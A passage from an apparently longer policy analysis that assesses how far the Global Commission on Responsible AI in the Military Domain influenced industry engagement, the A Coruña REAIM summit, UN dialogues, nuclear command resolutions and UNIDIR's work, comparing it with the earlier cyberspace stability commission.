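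The opposite worry is regulatory capture, in which companies gain undue influence over the rules meant to govern them. Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun discuss it in the SIPRI essay *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), which is based on the institute's longer report about the military AI industry. They see clear advantages in involving companies. Many states have told the UN that industry can keep the rules technically realistic and help put them into practice.

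States have also insisted that they alone should make the final decisions. Blanchard and Bruun answer that formal control does not guarantee independent judgement. Officials also need enough knowledge to set the terms on which companies take part. If a supplier calls a proposed safety test impossible, an official who relies on that supplier to explain the technology may not be able to tell whether the test is just expensive.

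The same reasoning applies to the Commission's relations with governments. The Commissioners had formal control of the text because they were solely responsible for it, but this does not prove that they used that control independently. They did, however, have the legal and technical expertise to judge what the ministries told them.

Companies have a growing financial interest in the outcome. Al-Monitor's *US AI giants join top arms makers amid record sales* (2026) reports that the 100 largest arms makers sold a record $766 billion of weapons and military services in 2025, up 7.7% from 2024. Anduril and Palantir, two American companies that specialise in military AI, entered the top 100 for the first time and grew fastest.

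Campaigners think such companies already have too much power. PAX and Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war* describes technology companies and arms makers merging into a new military-industrial complex, dominated by a few companies with unusually close ties to governments. It says companies have abandoned their own ethical limits, and it calls for binding international rules. Privacy International's *Time to address the human rights implications of AI* (2026), a contribution to UN discussions in Geneva, calls on companies to stop supplying AI for the use of force until such rules and effective safeguards exist. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes corporate influence over AI regulation as a threat to the rule of law. These arguments concern AI policy in general, not the Commission.

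The Commission's requests to companies were much milder than Privacy International's. It asked for better testing, reporting and tracking, but not for a halt to sales. Although companies were kept off the panel, they would not find its demands very hard to accept. One possible reason is that the ministries commenting on the draft are also the industry's customers and want to keep buying. Another is that most Commissioners thought military AI could be used responsibly.

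There seems to be little published criticism or defence of the Commission itself. The closest to criticism comes from Bruun and Goussac, who credit the Commission and several states with bringing the "responsible by design" approach into the policy debate, but warn that focusing on lawful design could lead states to trust their suppliers too much. They found hardly any references to international humanitarian law on the websites and recruitment pages of companies including Anduril, Palantir, BAE Systems and Anthropic. Even a well-designed system can contribute to violations if soldiers use it in conditions it was not built for, and the legal duties fall mainly on states. Bruun and Goussac therefore want states to be able to check suppliers' claims themselves, for example through independent tests and contracts that require disclosure.

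Much of this criticism is compatible with the Commission's report, which covers training and use as well as design and does not treat compliance as the supplier's job alone. The criticism applies better to governments that adopt the slogan without the rest of the advice. Goussac had commented on the Commission's draft and so was not a complete outsider.

SIPRI has since involved companies more directly. In September 2026 it brought them together with ministries, academics and international organisations to discuss how to design and buy lawful military AI (SIPRI, 2026). The meeting was closed, which may have helped participants speak frankly but prevents outsiders from judging who influenced whom. The Commission could have avoided that problem by inviting written comments from companies and publishing them alongside those of the ministries.

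## What can be traced to the Commission's work?

By December 2026, the UN's disarmament chief had praised the Commission's report and 35 states had cited it in a summit document. There is little evidence that any government changed its policy because of the report. Some later events match the Commission's recommendations, but most of these events have earlier origins.

### An audience at the UN

The Commission contributed to UN discussions before it had settled on its own advice. In 2025 the UN Secretary-General was gathering views for a report on military AI under General Assembly resolution 79/239. GC REAIM's *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, which Thompson Chengeta first drafted, described benefits and dangers but made no firm proposals. It said that AI might help inspectors verify arms control agreements, and that large swarms of drones that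 target people could become a new kind of weapon of mass destruction.

According to the submission, members were still discussing a possible agreement on incidents between autonomous systems and an expert body to guide testing. The proposed agreement reappeared in the final report. Some members considered it a red line to put AI into the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, but the final recommendation covers only the decision to authorise an attack.

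The UN Secretary-General's report of June 2025, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, mainly summarises states' submissions. The report also reprints the Commission's submission under "civil society", although a foreign ministry created the Commission. This put the text in front of every delegation, but the UN reprinted other contributors' submissions too, so inclusion does not mean that the Secretary-General agreed with the Commission.

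The finished report got more attention. On 16 October 2025, the Netherlands, former Commission members and HCSS held an event in New York alongside the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, gave opening remarks. According to the UN's account, she praised the report's guidance for each stage of an AI system's life and its accessible technical explanations, and suggested that the Commission's mix of regions and disciplines could be a model for connecting research with policy.

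Nakamitsu also credited the report with a red line against AI selecting and engaging targets autonomously, but the Commission had only quoted another body's red line on targeting, without adopting it. Nakamitsu and Michael Horowitz, one of the report's drafters, highlighted its call for a legally binding instrument on human control of nuclear weapons, although the Commission also accepted national declarations. Diplomats who relied on the event would have thought the Commission had asked for more than it did.

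The launch was unusual for an advisory panel, but the Dutch government helped to host it, so it is better evidence of Dutch diplomatic support than of demand from other states. Nakamitsu said the report's "real value will be measured by the actions it inspires".

### The A Coruña summit

The third REAIM summit was held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. In its UN submission, GC REAIM had expected the summit in September 2025, the month the Commission published its report. Because the summit came later, the Commission no longer existed when governments discussed its findings there.

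*Pathways to Action*, the REAIM summit's outcome document, contains the clearest official citation of the Commission. In it, the endorsing states "take note of" the Commission's report and recommendations, in particular the emphasis on responsibility by design, risk-based governance, and oversight throughout a system's life.

"Take note" is about the weakest phrase diplomats use to acknowledge a document. The UN General Assembly decided in 2001 that, in its resolutions, the phrase expresses neither approval nor disapproval. REAIM is not a UN body, but its diplomats use much the same vocabulary. A state could therefore endorse *Pathways to Action* without accepting any of the Commission's recommendations.

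The document picks out particular ideas, which is slightly more favourable to the Commission than a bare mention. It later invites states, companies and others to "develop and promote a 'responsible by design' approach" from planning to decommissioning. The Commission probably helped to get that sentence included, but it may not have done so alone, because several states had also promoted the approach, as Bruun and Goussac note.

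The rest of the document overlaps with the Commission's advice on technical and administrative matters much more than on its politically difficult proposals:

| Subject | The Commission's advice | *Pathways to Action* |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Address legal and ethical problems from the earliest stage | Same idea, under the name "responsible by design" |
| Records | Log settings, outputs and human interventions | Keep audit trails and report incidents |
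| Decision support | Train commanders to question the software | Software should support human judgement, not replace it |
| Clashes between states | A binding agreement on AI incidents | Voluntary confidence-building, with crisis communication as an option |
| Nuclear weapons | A binding agreement on human control | No mention |
| Permanent dialogue | A yearly REAIM meeting as a starting point | No permanent forum; future REAIM hosts should strengthen links with industry |

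Only 35 of the 85 states at the summit endorsed the document, according to BTW Media. About 60 had endorsed each of the earlier texts. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that neither country joined. China had not endorsed the Seoul Blueprint either, but the United States had endorsed both earlier texts. The head of the Chinese delegation, Li Chijiang, instead presented China's concept of "human-centered" military AI.

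The Commission's report is unlikely to have caused this drop. The United States was pulling back from international talks on military AI more generally and voted against the main UN resolution on the subject. But the drop limits the citation's significance, since the two most important military AI powers did not even take note of the report.

The Commission may have had more influence on the Seoul Blueprint of 2024, which more states endorsed. GC REAIM says it contributed to the Blueprint but does not identify any passage it wrote or changed. The Commissioners had met only once before the Seoul summit, so any contribution probably came from individual members, the secretariat, or a small amount of shared work.

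### Law, nuclear weapons and testing

The Commission's first core recommendation was to base military AI on international law and spell out which uses are unlawful. The A Coruña document supports the first part by calling on states to comply with applicable law and conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, but it does not list unlawful uses.

States have made some progress on autonomous weapons in the older talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026, 128 states agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years. This fell well short of the binding ban that many of them wanted, though the instrument could eventually clarify which weapons are unlawful. The Commission did not recommend a new ban and can take little credit for the agreement.

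No legally binding agreement on AI and nuclear weapons exists. The closest development is General Assembly resolution 80/23 of 1 December 2025, which demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The resolution is broader than the Commission's recommendation but does not bind states. The General Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

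A government could be committed to human control of launch decisions, as France, the United Kingdom and the United States are, and still object to a resolution about the whole command system, which includes early-warning and communications software. These votes therefore do not mean that the six want machines to launch nuclear weapons. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an analysis by the Indian think tank ORF, describes the resolution as a cautious step towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry and uneven commitments.

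The REAIM summits have gone backwards on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The Seoul Blueprint stressed its importance, but the A Coruña document does not mention nuclear weapons, although it was written after the Commission had made nuclear control one of its five core recommendations.

The third recommendation, for national policies with rigorous training and testing, has the most support in the A Coruña document. The document calls for states to test systems for their specific intended uses, train operators before they use a system in the field, update risk assessments, and consider appointing a chief responsible AI officer. All of these measures are close to the Commission's approach.

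Much of the Commission's advice is close to earlier advice. A US-led political declaration of 2023 had already called for rigorous testing across the lifecycle and proper training, and the Netherlands told the UN that it had endorsed that declaration. A defence ministry that introduced stricter tests in 2026 might have been following the Commission, the declaration or the advice of its own engineers. Clear evidence of the Commission's influence would be a procurement rule or training manual that cited its report, or an official saying that the report had led to a change. No government appears to have published such evidence. Militaries keep many of their procedures secret, so some influence may not be visible to outsiders.

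### A permanent dialogue

States have come closest to carrying out the fourth recommendation, for a permanent international dialogue. The order of events suggests that they would probably have gone in this direction anyway:

- **December 2024.** The General Assembly passed resolution 79/239, which led to the Secretary-General's report.
- **June 2025.** The Secretary-General published the report, which recommended a permanent and inclusive dialogue on military AI.
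- **September 2025.** The Commission published its report with a similar recommendation.
- **October 2025.** The Netherlands put forward a draft resolution to continue the UN process.
- **December 2025.** The General Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/58, which called for three days of informal talks.
- **June 2026.** The talks took place in Geneva.
- **October 2026.** On the 30th, the First Committee adopted a resolution that mandates structured dialogues in 2027 and 2028.

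The Secretary-General could not have taken the idea from the Commission's submission, which contained no concrete proposals. Nakamitsu said the Commission's recommendation echoed the Secretary-General's. Commissioners or advisers may have suggested the idea privately before June 2025, but there is no public evidence of this.

UNODA quotes the paragraphs of resolution 80/58 that set up the talks. In them, the General Assembly asks states to discuss the Secretary-General's report. It also opens the talks to academics, campaigners and companies, as the Commission wanted and as the REAIM summits already did.

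The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the REAIM process and then promoted the resolution at the UN. The Commission's recommendation and the UN talks therefore both stem from the policy of those two governments. The report may still have helped them, because it gave them an independent expert argument for a dialogue just as they were looking for support. The Dutch disarmament ambassador mentioned the draft resolution at the October event. Dutch diplomats had 63 co-sponsors when they introduced the draft, according to a United Nations transcript. The General Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia voting against. Given the size of that majority, the report is very unlikely to have decided the outcome.

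The Geneva talks covered current military practice in more detail than the Commission had. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes presentations on automated targeting, including the Maven Smart System, which US forces had used to help identify targets in Iran earlier that year. Many participants worried that faster decisions would leave less time for human judgement. They considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, but reached no consensus. The United States did not attend, and Russia firmly opposed binding measures.

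Participants largely agreed that more talks would be useful. Song Si-jin, the South Korean ambassador who had also spoken at the Commission's New York event, proposed that states spend the following months preparing next steps for the General Assembly. The Commission does not appear in Klare's account of the meeting.

The dialogues in 2027 and 2028 give the process more continuity but do not make it a permanent forum. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, think the Geneva talks could lead to a single forum for military AI and related issues. They expect this to be difficult because so many initiatives already exist and the great powers are reluctant to make rules together. Such a forum would fulfil the Commission's aim by a different route from the yearly REAIM meeting the Commission suggested. REAIM has not become a yearly summit, as it held none in 2025.

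### Experts and industry

The Commission's fifth recommendation was a central network of experts. The closest thing to it is at UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, which set up a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in summer 2026. *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that UNIDIR planned to launch a forum within the centre on 22 October for people from all relevant sectors and regions. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do, so it is too early to tell whether it will help states build their own expertise, as the Commission wanted.

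Geiss said that the centre had received money from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. This support is surprisingly broad, since China and the United States had both declined to endorse the A Coruña document. Governments may find it easier to fund research and discussion than to endorse even voluntary principles.

UNIDIR is also writing guidance for companies. Its *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026), a project page from January, describes plans for practical, voluntary guidelines. In October, Geiss described the framework as still in development. For now, the Commission's guidance is more specific on some points, such as measuring error rates and tracking repurposed products.

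UNIDIR's approach has a lot in common with the Commission's. Geiss argued, much as the Commission did, that companies' design and development decisions determine whether a military system is reliable and can operate lawfully. Neither body can force companies to comply. UNIDIR's advantage is that it planned to consult the defence technology companies, software developers, subcontractors and investors who were largely missing from the Commission's process.

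It is unclear whether UNIDIR's framework draws on the Commission's report. Giacomo Persi Paoli, who runs UNIDIR's programme on security and technology, advised the Commission and, at the New York event, praised responsibility by design for making responsibility a deliberate choice. But Persi Paoli could just as easily have brought UNIDIR's ideas to the Commission as taken the Commission's ideas back to UNIDIR.

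### The precedent of the cyberspace commission

The Netherlands had tried this model before. In 2017 it helped launch the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an international panel on how states and others should behave online. HCSS ran that panel's secretariat with the EastWest Institute, an American think tank.

The cyberspace commission's best-known proposal was a rule to protect the "public core" of the internet, the systems that the whole network needs to work, such as those that direct traffic and translate website names into numerical addresses. Under the rule, neither states nor anyone else should intentionally and substantially damage the public core's "general availability or integrity". The concept came from a 2015 proposal by a Dutch government advisory council. The commission turned it into a short rule and published it in November 2017.

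The wording soon appeared in official texts. The Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a voluntary declaration that France launched in November 2018, includes an almost identical principle. The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which is binding law, gives the EU's cybersecurity agency the task of supporting policies to protect the "public core of the open internet". In 2021 a UN working group of all member states agreed by consensus on a report that refers to the internet's "general availability and integrity", though it left out the term "public core".

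There is much stronger evidence for the cyberspace commission's influence than for GC REAIM's. The cyberspace commission used an unusual phrase that readers can recognise in later documents and follow from one to the next. GC REAIM's phrase "responsible by design" is harder to trace because engineers and officials already used many similar expressions.

The cyberspace commission also had better political connections. One of its members, Marietje Schaake, sat in the European Parliament while it was considering the Cybersecurity Act. GC REAIM had nobody in that position. Protecting the basic systems of the internet was also a simpler request, because nearly every government depends on them, whereas limits on military AI can require a state to give up something its generals want.

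GC REAIM has had less time to have an effect, but the Paris Call came out only a year after the public core rule, and GC REAIM's report is already fourteen months old. The A Coruña document is the closest equivalent to the Paris Call, and nothing yet corresponds to the Cybersecurity Act.

Timing may explain some of the difference. The cyberspace commission published its rule two years before its final report, so its members could promote it while the commission still had staff and meetings. GC REAIM published its recommendations only at the end of its work, and it had already closed when Nakamitsu, at the New York event, encouraged it to give priority to putting them into practice.

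Former members could still give talks, and HCSS could publicise the report. But nobody had a mandate to help a defence ministry adapt the lifecycle guidance, propose wording for the A Coruña document in the Commission's name, or correct the impression that the report had adopted a red line on targeting. Nobody was assigned to ask governments a year later which recommendations they had used. A small secretariat could have sent them a questionnaire, and the answers would have shown whether the report had changed any national procedures that outsiders cannot see.
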